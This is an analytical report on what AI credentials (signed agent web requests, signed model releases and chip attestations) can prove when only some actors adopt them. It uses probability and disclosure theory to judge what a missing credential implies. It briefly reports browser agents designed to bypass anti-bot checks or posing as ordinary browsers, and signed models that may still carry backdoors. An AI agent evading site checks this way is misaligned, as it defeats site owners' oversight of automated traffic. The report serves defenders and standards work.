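# Partial adoption of AI verification: what credentials can and cannot establish when some actors stay outside

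## Three kinds of AI credential and the actors outside them

An AI credential is evidence, usually a digital signature, that lets a party prove a stated fact about itself, its model or its hardware. Developers sign the model files they release, and operators sign the web requests their AI agents send. Some hardware can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about its own identity, state or use. Each of these schemes has participants and non-participants, so anyone who relies on credentials has to decide what to conclude about a party that shows none.

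A small online shop might receive two requests for the same product page, both from AI agents, programs in which a language model reads pages and chooses actions on a user's behalf. One agent is the Cloud browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's help page for site owners, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, it signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol for identifying automated traffic. Its request has three extra header lines, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers, and the name of the website that publishes the key for checking it. The other agent's request has none of these lines, and its User-Agent header, the line that identifies the client software, describes an ordinary Chrome browser.

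The shop can establish that whoever signed the first request holds the private key matching one published on ChatGPT's website. For the unsigned request, it has only a network address and a self-description that anyone could type. It cannot tell whether an agent sent that request, since a person at a laptop could produce the same lines. Nor can it conclude that the sender's operator has stayed out of Web Bot Auth. In its May 2026 guide, *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google tells site owners that it signs only some of its own agent's requests and that they should fall back on checking network addresses for the rest.

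Self-descriptions are weak evidence even when nobody means to deceive. The programmer Simon Willison published the headers of a signed request that a ChatGPT agent sent in August 2025. The User-Agent header described a Mac, but another header gave the platform as Linux. Only the signature headers let a website verify that the request came from ChatGPT.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a program generates together. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the signer's software combines it with the private key and outputs a short string called the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without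 the private key. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, say the main uses of signatures are to detect unauthorised changes and authenticate the signer. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed.

A passed signature check proves only that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The holder might have stolen the key. The key is also only a number, so the checker (the party that receives a credential, or finds none, and decides what to do) needs something else to connect it with a name. In Web Bot Auth, the connection is a web address. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft by Meunier and Major (2026) for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how the signer publishes its public keys at an address it controls and the checker fetches them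 over an encrypted connection. Whoever controls the address counts as the signer. Someone who copies a signed message can also resend it, and the copy will pass until the signature expires. The signature in the request that Willison logged was valid for one hour.

### From claim to decision

All three schemes follow the same steps. Somebody makes a claim, an issuer creates or vouches for a credential, a checker receives the credential as evidence and tests it, and somebody decides what to do. Different organisations often handle these steps. With the "signed agents" described in Cloudflare's *The age of agents* (2025), for example, the platform running the agent creates the signature, Cloudflare (a company that filters traffic for websites) validates it, and the site owner sets the policy.

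A signed model release carries the claim that its files came from a certain publisher and that nobody has altered them since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists every file with its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and signs the whole list. Passing the signature check gives no information about how the model behaves. HiddenLayer, the security firm where Wickens works, illustrates this with the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid signature.

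An agent credential asserts that a holder of a key listed at a certain address signed a request. Meunier and Major state explicitly that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't establish that a language model took part. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as a bot can log in to a person's account. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

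A compute attestation is a claim that a particular chip is genuine, is in a certain state or has done certain work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how security features inside AI chips could log traces of the chips' activity for confidential analysis, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies involved. Even if such a log showed that a training run stayed under an agreed number of operations, Baker and colleagues note that it would take a separate analysis to find out whether that limit addresses the danger that motivated it. The log would also cover only declared chips, so they treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task.

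So no credential in any of the schemes certifies that a model is safe, an agent is benign or a computation is permitted. Whoever makes the final decision has to judge those things.

| | Signed model release | Agent credential | Compute attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The publisher, sometimes with an authority that vouches for its key | The agent's operator or the platform that runs it | The chip, with a key that its manufacturer vouches for |
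| Evidence | Signature over a list of file fingerprints | Signature over parts of a web request | Signed report from the hardware |
| Checker | The user who downloads the model, or the hub that hosts it | The website, or a service that filters its traffic | A cloud customer, a regulator or another state |
| Decision | Load the model or leave it | Serve, limit or refuse the request | Accept the declared use or investigate |

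### Four results a checker can get

In their guidance headed "Verifier Outcomes", Meunier and Major ask checkers to distinguish three outcomes. A request is verified if the signature and key validate. It is invalid if the signature, the parts of the message it covers, the key or the dates fail a check. It is unverified if the checker cannot get enough information to decide, for example because the list of public keys did not load. This list needs a fourth outcome, missing, for requests that arrive without a credential.

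The same four cases occur with model releases and chips. A model release is invalid if one of its files no longer matches its fingerprint, unverified if the user cannot obtain the key needed to check the signature, and missing its credential if the publisher never made one. A chip's attestation is invalid if its report fails the check, unverified if the checker cannot reach the manufacturer's service, and missing if the chip has no attestation function.

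Results other than "verified" have causes too different for a site to treat them all as suspicious. An invalid signature may be a forgery, or it may come from an honest sender whose request went through a proxy (an intermediate server) that rewrote the page address, so that the shop no longer receives the message the sender signed. Unverified results often come from an outage, and they arrive in clumps. If one operator's key list goes offline, every request that names it can become unverified at every checker whose stored copy expires before the list is back. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat "unverified" as one signal among several while the protocol is being introduced, which they consider safer than counting it as either a pass or a failure.

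A request also counts as unverified if the checker loads the key list successfully but the key is not on it. A missing key is informative because operators withdraw keys, for instance after a theft, by taking them off the list. A checker that records only "unverified" does not distinguish a withdrawn key from a server that was down.

An impostor who lacks the private key gains nothing by attaching a bad signature and can simply leave it off. The request then moves from "invalid" to "missing", along with all the traffic that never had a credential. Meunier and Major nonetheless write that a checker who sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender", since most web requests carry none. Baker and colleagues describe a very different setting, in which states have agreed to let others verify their compliance and refusing to cooperate can itself count as a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.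 How much a missing credential should raise the estimated probability of harm depends a good deal on who had agreed to show one.

### Signing is half of adoption

Under Web Bot Auth, the client chooses whether to sign its requests, and the website chooses how to treat signed and unsigned ones. If nobody has configured the shop's server to read the signature lines, it would treat an impostor using ChatGPT's name the same way it treats ChatGPT.

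Intermediaries do much of the checking. OpenAI names four companies (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel) that verify its signatures automatically. A site that uses none of them may have to verify the requests itself. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, an article from the signing-tool project Sigstore, says that users of models can run the check themselves or trust the model hub to do it. Trusting the hub is easier, but the user then depends on the hub having actually checked.

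A figure for coverage (the share of actors, models, requests or chips that carry a credential) can be accurate and still greatly overstate how much traffic gets any protection, because a signature protects a request only if the receiving site checks it. Suppose operators sign 40% of agent requests, and 25% of agent requests go to sites that check signatures. If signing and checking are unrelated, 10% of requests are both signed and checked. If they are related, the overlap could be anything from zero to 25%.

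How websites treat agents also changes the incentive to identify oneself. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited the 10,000 most popular sites with clients that differed only in the User-Agent line. Of these sites, 21% refused a client that called itself ChatGPT-User without proof but served the same page to one that called itself Chrome. They also sent a genuine Claude fetcher, which connects from a network address that Anthropic publishes, to pages that had refused their imitation of it, and it received 77% of those pages. The proof was an address, not a signature, so this is only indirect evidence for Web Bot Auth. An honest operator that cannot prove its agent's identity therefore has a reason to describe the agent as a browser.

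### Why a credential may be missing

Some non-participants are unaware of the scheme, or have never given their agents separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (passwords for programs). An agent that uses a shared key has no separate identity to prove.

Other actors cannot pay or comply, and the three schemes differ a lot in what they require. Signing a model or a web request takes a key pair and freely available software. An AI chip without the right security features cannot attest to anything, and Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace such chips. Inability therefore probably explains many more missing attestations than missing model signatures.

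Other actors could take part but would rather not. Signing removes an agent's anonymity, and Meunier and Major say that an agent which wishes to stay unidentified should not use their protocol. A journalist investigating a company, for example, might not want the company to recognise the agent reading its website. Baker and colleagues caution that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, so a government might refuse monitoring even if it had no forbidden project to hide.

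A credential can also be lost in transit even when the sender is a participant and did everything right. OpenAI advises site owners who find they are blocking legitimate traffic to check that their proxies preserve the three signature headers. The OMS format stores the signature in a separate file from the model, so anyone who copies only the model files to another host leaves the signature behind.

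Finally, some actors evade checks. The AI Agent Index, a survey of thirty deployed agents, reports that developers designed some browser agents explicitly to bypass anti-bot systems. Companies defend this by arguing that the agent acts for a user, so evasion does not prove malice. Harmful operators also don't need to evade checks, because they can publish a key, sign every request, and set up a new address once websites block the old one.

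In every case the shop sees a request with no signature, and nothing in the request records the reason, which lies with the sender or the route. Each reason always produces a missing credential, so the absence cannot shift the odds between one reason and another. If the shop believed beforehand that careless operators outnumber evasive ones by twenty to one among senders without a credential, it should believe the same after seeing the request. Human visitors also send no credential, and many agents are hard to tell from them because they run on a standard browser engine and send its generic User-Agent line. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents by their technical traces, concludes that agents which do not identify themselves make voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective. That is right about recognising non-participants but too strong in general, because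 a participant's signature still identifies the participant however many others abstain.

Under Meunier and Major's September version of the draft, the shop may refuse an unsigned request and invite the client to sign. A participant that had left only that request unsigned can comply. An unaware operator's software will not be able to process the invitation, an operator that wants privacy will decline it, and a proxy that strips signatures will strip the next one too. An evader can return and describe itself differently. To tell these cases apart, the shop needs evidence from outside the credential, such as network addresses or the visitor's behaviour on the site.

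## What a missing credential can show

A missing credential is evidence that an actor is harmful only if harmful actors go without one more often than harmless actors do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the strength of that evidence from three numbers: the share of actors that are harmful (q), the share of harmless actors that have a credential (h), and the share of harmful actors that have one (b).

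Imagine 1,000 operators of AI agents, 50 of them harmful, so that q is 5%. Suppose 90% of the harmless operators sign their requests and none of the harmful ones do. That leaves 95 harmless operators without a signature (10% of 950) alongside all 50 harmful ones. If the online shop meets one of these 145 unsigned operators at random, the chance that it is harmful is 50/145, or 34.5%. In letters, the same count is:

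P(harmful | missing) = q(1 − b) / [q(1 − b) + (1 − q)(1 − h)]

The numerator is the share of all actors that are harmful and have no credential. The denominator adds the harmless actors that have none.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Before seeing the request, the shop puts the odds of harm at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. It then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, (1 − b)/(1 − h), which is how many times more likely a missing credential is from a harmful actor than from a harmless one. Here the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, so the odds become 10 to 19, which is again a probability of 34.5%.

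With q kept at 5%, other values of h and b give these results:

| h: harmless actors with a credential | b: harmful actors with a credential | Harmless without one (of 950) | Harmful without one (of 50) | Likelihood ratio | P(harmful, given a missing credential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 855 | 50 | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 475 | 50 | 2 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 0% | 95 | 50 | 10 | 34.5% |
| 99% | 0% | 9.5 | 50 | 100 | 84% |
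| 90% | 50% | 95 | 25 | 5 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 95 | 5 | 1 | 5% |

Raising h, the share of harmless actors who have a credential, from 10% to 50% adds only four percentage points to the probability that an actor without one is harmful. Raising h from 90% to 99% adds almost fifty, because the likelihood ratio depends on the share of harmless actors who lack a credential, and that share falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%. Even if no harmful actor ever gets a credential, an actor without one is more likely to be harmless than harmful until h passes about 94.7%.

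The starting share q matters just as much. With h at 90% and b at zero, the likelihood ratio is 10 whatever q is, but the probability of harm after a missing credential is 9% if q is 1% and 71% if q is 20%. "Harmful" also needs a definition before anyone can put a number on it. A shop worried about bulk copying of its catalogue and a shop worried about card fraud are asking about different actors, who may have different reasons to sign or not.

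### Choosing the population

Most visitors to the shop's product page may well be people, who do not sign their requests. Suppose people make up 70% of the harmless visitors, and 90% of the harmless agents sign. Then h for that page is 27%, the likelihood ratio is 1.4, and an unsigned visitor has a 6.7% chance of being harmful. If the shop also runs an ordering interface that only agents use, and harmless agents sign at the same rate there, h is 90%. With the same q, an unsigned visitor to that interface has a 34.5% chance of being harmful.

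On the product page, h could never exceed 30% even if every harmless agent signed. Evidence from outside the credential can change this. If a visitor opens forty pages in three seconds, the shop can be fairly sure the visitor is an agent. It can then compare the visitor only with other agents, so the missing signature is stronger evidence.

The unit of counting can mislead in a similar way. If one operator signs all of its 900 requests, and 100 other operators send one unsigned request each, credentials cover 90% of requests but only about 1% of operators. The shop needs the operator figure to estimate what an unsigned operator is likely to be, and the request figure to judge requests.

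### Testing the Web Bot Auth rule

In August 2026, Meunier and Major added section 6.12, on unsigned requests, to their Web Bot Auth draft. They write there that a checker cannot conclude from a missing signature that the sender is a program, that it is a person or that it is trying to evade something. More generally, they write that nobody can infer anything about a sender from a signal that the sender left out. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the version that the working group adopted on 1 September, keeps the passage word for word.

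As a claim about probability, the rule is exactly right when h equals b, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. It is nearly right when few actors of either kind sign. If h is 10% and b is zero, a shop that follows the rule uses 5% where the correct figure is 5.5%, and no shop knows its share of harmful visitors to within half a percentage point. The rule fails badly when harmless actors sign far more often than harmful ones. If h is 99% and b is zero, the shop still uses 5%, but the correct figure is 84%.

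A checker also cannot follow the rule and still treat a valid signature as a good sign. The shop's initial estimate of 5% must equal the average of its estimates after seeing a signature and after seeing none, weighted by how often each happens. So if a signature lowers the estimate, a missing one must raise it. The two shifts can be very unequal. With h at 10% and b at zero, a signature lowers the estimate from 5% to zero, while a missing one, which is the case for 905 of the 1,000 operators, raises it only to 5.5%. Meunier and Major are consistent here, since they also deny that a signature shows an agent to be benign.

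Meunier and Major support the rule by comparing an unsigned request with a failed attempt to load a signer's list of keys, which also proves nothing about the signer. The comparison is weak because operators choose whether to sign, and those who do may differ from those who do not. A server outage hits harmful and harmless operators about equally often, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Meunier and Major do count a key's absence from an operator's list as evidence, because the operator is supposed to list every working key. An absence is informative where people expect completeness, and nobody yet expects every web request to be signed.

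As more agents sign their requests, a missing signature becomes good evidence that a person sent the request. Suppose 30% of the shop's requests come from agents. If agents sign 10% of their requests, 27.8% of the unsigned requests are automated, which is hardly different from 30%. If agents sign 90%, the figure falls to 4.1%. When an agent did send an unsigned request, the missing signature can also become stronger evidence of harm as signing spreads.

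### Estimating h and b

A shop cannot calculate h or b from its logs, because the logs do not record which visitors are harmful. It can estimate s, the share of all actors that have a credential. But s is a weighted average of the two rates, s = qb + (1 − q)h, so many combinations of h and b produce the same s.

Even so, s and q together put a ceiling on how bad a missing credential can look. Harmful actors without a credential cannot be more than q of the population, and actors of any kind without a credential are 1 − s of it, so:

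P(harmful | missing) ≤ q / (1 − s)

If q is 5%, the ceiling is 5.6% when a tenth of all actors have a credential, 10% when half do, and 50% when nine tenths do. The true figure reaches the ceiling only if no harmful actor has a credential, and it may be much lower. So at low coverage, the Web Bot Auth rule cannot lead a site to trust unsigned visitors much more than it should, whatever the value of b.

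At high coverage the site does need h and b, and small errors in h have large effects. If h is 97% instead of 99%, with b at zero, the probability of harm falls from 84% to 64%. Telling 97% from 99% requires counting the harmless actors without credentials, who are the hardest to find. Nottingham (2026) notes in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that bots are getting harder to classify because crawlers increasingly run "headless" browsers, which are ordinary browsers without a visible window. If a site can't tell unsigned bots from people, it can't count the harmless unsigned bots.

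A site that checks unsigned visitors more closely will underestimate b. It learns about harmful actors mostly by catching them, so most of those it records will be unsigned. The low estimate makes a missing signature look like stronger evidence that a visitor is harmful, which seems to justify checking unsigned visitors more closely still. The site could break this cycle by investigating a random sample of signed visitors just as closely.

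Neither rate is fixed, either. If sites start to punish missing signatures, harmful operators have a reason to start signing. In the example with h at 90%, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 5 if half of the harmful operators sign, and to 1 if nine in ten do. (Harmful actors may even adopt a credential more readily than harmless ones, a case that belongs under false assurance.) So a site that measured h and b before introducing a penalty could not assume that they were the same afterwards.

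### The case for the rule as a default

Section 6.12 is wrong as a general claim about evidence, but there are good reasons for a protocol to start from it. Meunier and Major are writing for every website, including the many that will never estimate h or b. At low coverage, ignoring missing signatures is a very small error, whereas treating them as suspicious without knowing the rates could be a large one that harms honest visitors.

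Some of those visitors have good reasons not to sign. At a working group meeting in Montréal in November 2025, minuted by the IETF (2025), Daniel Gillmor described a bot run by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous person would see. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices. Samuel Schlesinger called the scenario very compelling and said that enabling a site to block such a bot would be a bad outcome. Alissa Cooper thought that commercial actors would be fine whatever the group decided, and that the group should focus on independent good actors with few resources. These independent actors are the harmless actors most likely to lack a credential, so the average h across all harmless actors overstates the share of independent ones that sign.

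A rule that treated missing signatures as suspicious could also become self-fulfilling. Sites would refuse unsigned bots, honest operators would have to sign to stay in business, h would rise, and the remaining unsigned bots would be more suspect than before. Nottingham reports the concern that a standard might lead to a web where all bots have to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to introduce and push some markets towards centralisation. Someone might still want that outcome, but they could not justify it by inference from today's traffic, which contains many harmless unsigned bots.

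A site also risks counting the same evidence twice. Most sites already check network addresses, request rates and the reputation of a visitor's network. Suppose harmful unsigned agents mostly come from rented servers with bad reputations. Once the shop has taken the address into account, the missing signature may add almost no information, because the shop must then calculate (1 − b)/(1 − h) among visitors from similar addresses. Meunier and Major recommend that sites keep using these older methods while signing spreads, and that they handle a request with an unverifiable signature as they would have without the signature.

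This supports the rule as a starting assumption where coverage is low or unknown, but not where there is good evidence that nearly all harmless actors of some kind have credentials. A publisher's declared scope (a public commitment that everything of a stated kind will carry its credential) can provide such evidence for that publisher's own releases.

### Why silence can count as the worst case

Economists have a theory of where numbers like those given so far for h and b come from. Under its assumptions, h rises to 100%, a result they call "unravelling". Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know the quality of their product and can prove it to buyers. These sellers may stay silent, but they cannot lie.

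Suppose five AI developers each run the same safety test on a model, and the models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers cannot see a score unless the developer proves it, and they pay each developer in proportion to the score they expect its model to have. Proof is free, and everyone knows that all five developers could prove their scores.

If all five developers stay silent, customers expect the average score, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 would earn more by proving their scores, so they do. Customers work out that the remaining scores are 20, 40 and 60, and now expect 40 from anyone silent. The developer with 60 therefore proves its score too. That leaves 20 and 40, with an average of 30, so the developer with 40 also proves its score. The developer with 20 gains nothing by doing so, because customers already expect 20 from anyone still silent.

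Developers cannot hide their scores by making vague claims. In the standard model, a developer may also prove a partial claim, such as "our score is at least 60". Customers reason that a developer with a score of 80 would have said "at least 80", so they conclude that the score is exactly 60.

The argument depends on several assumptions: that proof takes no money or effort, that customers know the developer could give it, that they notice when it doesn't and draw the right conclusion, and that everyone agrees which scores are better. The last assumption is already a problem for AI credentials. A signature on a web request identifies the signer rather than giving a score, so it works like a good score only if sites favor that signer. An unknown operator gains little by proving its name, and an operator that sites refuse on sight loses by it. Some of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested,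 for instance, refused a self-declared ChatGPT agent but not a browser. The same identity can therefore work like a good score at one site and a bad score at another.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on how sellers reveal quality. One of the main questions it identifies in the field is why unravelling fails and sellers don't disclose voluntarily. Two of the classic answers closely match reasons for lacking an AI credential.

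### When proof is costly

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia added a cost to disclosure. In the example, if proving a score costs a developer the equivalent of 15 points, the developers with 80 and 100 still prove theirs, since they keep 65 and 85, compared with 60 if they stay silent. Customers then expect a silent developer to score 40, so the developer with 60 also discloses, because it keeps 45. But the developer with 40 would keep only 25 by disclosing, less than the 30 customers now expect of a silent developer, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops. Customers are right to value a silent developer at 30, not 20, because the silent group includes the developer with 40 as well as the one with 20.

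When proof costs more, silence is weaker evidence against a developer. If proof costs 25 points, the developer with 60 also stays silent, and observers value a silent developer at 40.

An actor that presents an AI credential often gives up anonymity rather than money, and for a price checker that loss may defeat the purpose of the visit. Nottingham groups price checkers with most malicious bots as bots that are anonymous on purpose, and says that some sites do not want bots to see commercially sensitive information such as prices. A verifier that knows credentials are a heavy burden, as they can be for owners of older chips, should expect many harmless actors to present none, which means a low h.

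Some drawbacks of carrying a credential are avoidable. The IETF's July draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) describes a scheme in which an organisation called an anchor vouches for a bot without revealing which of its customers the bot belongs to. The site could not use the scheme to block one particular bot or link its visits. An operator that only wanted to avoid tracking would then have less reason to go without a credential. The Consumer Reports bot would not benefit, because it would still have to reveal that it is a bot. If the scheme caught on, h would rise, and a missing credential would count more heavily against the bots that still had a reason to go without one.

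### When nobody knows whether there is anything to show

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) instead models disclosure as free and drops the assumption that the audience knows whether the silent party has any information to disclose.

In an example with ten developers, five have the scores from before (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100) and five have never had their models tested. The untested models would average 60 if tested, and customers cannot tell an untested developer from one hiding a bad result. The developers with 60, 80 and 100 still disclose. The silent group is then the five untested developers and the two with scores of 20 and 40, with an average of (300 + 60)/7, or about 51. Both developers with low scores are better off silent, and customers value the one with 20 at more than twice its true score.

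Bad developers need untested ones to hide among. If there were fifty developers and still only five untested, with nine tested developers at each of the five scores, everyone scoring 40 or more would disclose. Customers would then value a silent developer at about 34, much closer to the worst case. Testing developers who previously couldn't prove anything can therefore do more to expose bad ones than persuading already tested developers to disclose.

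Many missing AI credentials fit Dye's model better than Verrecchia's. Agents on shared API keys, chips without an attestation function and signatures lost in transit all leave the checker without a credential, just as a party with something to hide would. A checker can learn more from a missing credential by first finding out whether the party could have provided one. For example, knowing that a chip model supports attestation rules out one innocent explanation when a chip of that model does not attest.

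Dye treats having evidence as a matter of luck, but developers can often obtain it. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) models a seller who does not know the quality of its asset and can pay for a test. In equilibrium, the test and the disclosure policy minimize the asset's value when the seller discloses nothing. When sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate. A signature check is also pass/fail, so even a widely adopted credential may reveal little about differences among its holders. Once a test is cheap and well known, "nobody has tested our model" is a weak excuse, because customers can ask why not.

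### Keeping silence uninformative on purpose

Google engineers once considered creating Dye's situation deliberately. In *Intent to Prototype*, Wiser (2023) announced work on Web Environment Integrity, a feature that would have let a website ask a visitor's browser for a signed token showing that the device's platform vouched for its software. An early objection was that sites would lock out people whose devices could not produce a token, such as those who had modified their phones. Wiser shared the concern and suggested a "holdback", in which the platform would withhold the token from some traffic even when it could provide one. A site that refused every visitor without a token would then also turn away many visitors with ordinary devices.

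The holdback works by capping h. If the platform withholds tokens from a random 10% of requests, h cannot exceed 90%, and the likelihood ratio of a missing token cannot exceed 10, even if no harmful actor has one. With q at 5%, the probability of harm after a missing token is at most 34.5%. A smaller holdback gives less protection, and at 1% the probability could reach 84%.

Wiser also saw that harmful actors could decline to send a token and hide among the held-back visitors. Anti-fraud companies had told the team that holdbacks would make the feature less valuable to them. Rick Byers, another participant in the discussion, replied that the same objection applies to anyone whose browser is too old or too new to have the feature. Byers suggested starting with a large holdback and shrinking it as long as there was evidence of benefit and none of harm. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the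 Chrome team, rejected the compromise, arguing that holdbacks would cancel the already marginal security benefit without effectively protecting particular browsers from being locked out.

*WEI?*, an article from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, predicted that Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal would lead some sites to block everyone without an "approved" operating system and browser. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023, according to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), so nobody found out how sites would have treated a missing credential. Still, any measure that protects honest people without a credential by keeping its absence ambiguous gives the same protection to harmful actors who don't present one.

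### How people respond to silence in the laboratory

Unravelling also requires an audience that draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which proof was free and everyone knew that the sender had something to disclose. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders for high ones. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and receivers should answer silence with a guess of 1.

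The senders reported favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones, so unravelling was incomplete. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders who expected generous guesses withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was a sensible response to the receivers they faced. Many receivers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high when a sender stayed silent, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

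Receivers can keep overrating senders who stay silent. Suppose receivers guess that every silent sender has a 2.5. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by saying nothing. The withheld numbers average 1.5, so receivers overrate these senders by an average of one point. The senders have no reason to change. Only the receivers can correct the error, and they need to learn the withheld numbers to do so.

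Scepticism was correct in the experiment because receivers knew that every sender had a number and could report it for free. A website knows neither of those things about an unsigned visitor, so at today's level of signing, a missing signature should barely change how suspicious it is. A site that applied the experiment's lesson would make the opposite mistake from the receivers and be too suspicious. The finding applies more directly where a checker knows that the silent party could easily have shown a credential. VoxEU's *behavioural economics voluntary disclosure*, a column on this line of research, argues that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For AI credentials, that would include telling them who was able to give proof.

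Feedback is also much scarcer outside the laboratory. A shop hears about some of its mistakes within weeks, for example when customers dispute payments. But someone who loads an unsigned model and never examines how it behaves may not find out whether the missing signature meant anything. A government that cannot locate another country's undeclared chips may not find out what a missing declaration meant either. Both could read too much or too little into a missing credential for years without any experience that would correct them.

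## Signed model releases among unsigned ones

A missing signature on an arbitrary model from a public hub is very weak evidence of anything, because researchers who have counted signatures found that hardly anyone signs. But if the model carries the name of a publisher that signs all its releases, a missing signature can come close to proving forgery. Model signing can therefore start to work one publisher at a time, long before most publishers sign.

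### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A released model is usually a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and smaller ones hold its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), the publisher signs a manifest that lists the hash of every file, so one signature covers the whole folder. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that if each file had its own signature, users would have to collect and check many of them, and the files could get out of sync. For extremely large models, the signing program can hash a file in portions.

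The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, then recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the listed one. If an attacker changes a single weight, that file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also updates the manifest, the publisher's signature fails. The attacker can sign the new manifest with a different key, and that signature will pass, but under a different signer's identity.

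Anyone can produce a valid signature under OMS, which accepts bare keys and self-signed certificates, so users have to know whose signature to expect. In IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, users enter the email address that IBM signs with and the login service that verifies it. IBM still labels the feature experimental. NVIDIA's users download a public certificate from NVIDIA's site. An intruder who controlled that site could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and only users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would be likely to notice.

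The timing of the check also matters. A check at download does not protect against someone editing the files on the company's server a month later. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking when a model reaches a hub, when a company selects it for an application, and when a developer uses it to build another model.

Passing signature verification establishes a model's origin and integrity, but not that the model behaves safely or that its training data was clean. In the OpenSSF podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group behind OMS, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a saved checkpoint. If a company signed a model trained from such a checkpoint, the signature would still be valid. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could tamper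 with a model between the end of training and its publication. Publishers can also sign claims about a model, such as which dataset they used for training. The signature proves who made the claim, but users still have to decide whether to believe it.

### What registries show about signing

The early counts cover signed commits, an older kind of signature. Hugging Face, the largest hub for sharing models, stores each model as a repository, and contributors can sign each change, or commit, they make to it. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) examined 63,182 model repositories copied in August 2022 and found signed commits in 132 of them, or 0.21%. Hugging Face also let organisations prove that they controlled a web domain, and 199 of 6,243 had done so. Only two of those 199 had any repository with signed commits.

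In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three registries for ordinary software to find out what makes people sign. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, has required signatures since 2005. PyPI, which distributes Python packages, removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing in March 2018 and deprecated signatures in May 2023. Docker Hub distributes container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) and has a dedicated signing tool. Hugging Face allowed signatures but had no policy on them.

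Schorlemmer and colleagues measured how many artifacts were signed, and how many of the signatures were valid, in packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. An artifact was a file on Maven and PyPI, a labelled version of an image on Docker Hub, and a commit on Hugging Face.

| Registry | Approach to signing | Artifacts signed, 2023 | Signatures valid, 2023 | Signatures valid, 2015–2023 |
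|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% | 68.5% |
| PyPI | De-emphasised, then deprecated | 0.2% | 48.4% | 50.2% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hugging Face | Optional, with no policy | 0.1% | 23.9% | 20.2% |

Signing was nearly universal on the one registry that required it, and it fell on PyPI after the registry stopped encouraging it. The evidence for mandates is weaker than the gap in the table suggests, because it comes from a single registry whose mandate began ten years before the data. The before-and-after tests also pick up some noise. After PyPI's change in 2018, signing rates on Docker Hub also showed a small but statistically significant shift, with no lasting trend.

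Docker Hub's perfect score is partly due to its signing tool, which does not let anyone upload a bad signature. Schorlemmer and colleagues therefore counted every signature they found there as valid. Blocking bad signatures still helps users, but even with this tool, 99% of the 2023 images had no signature.

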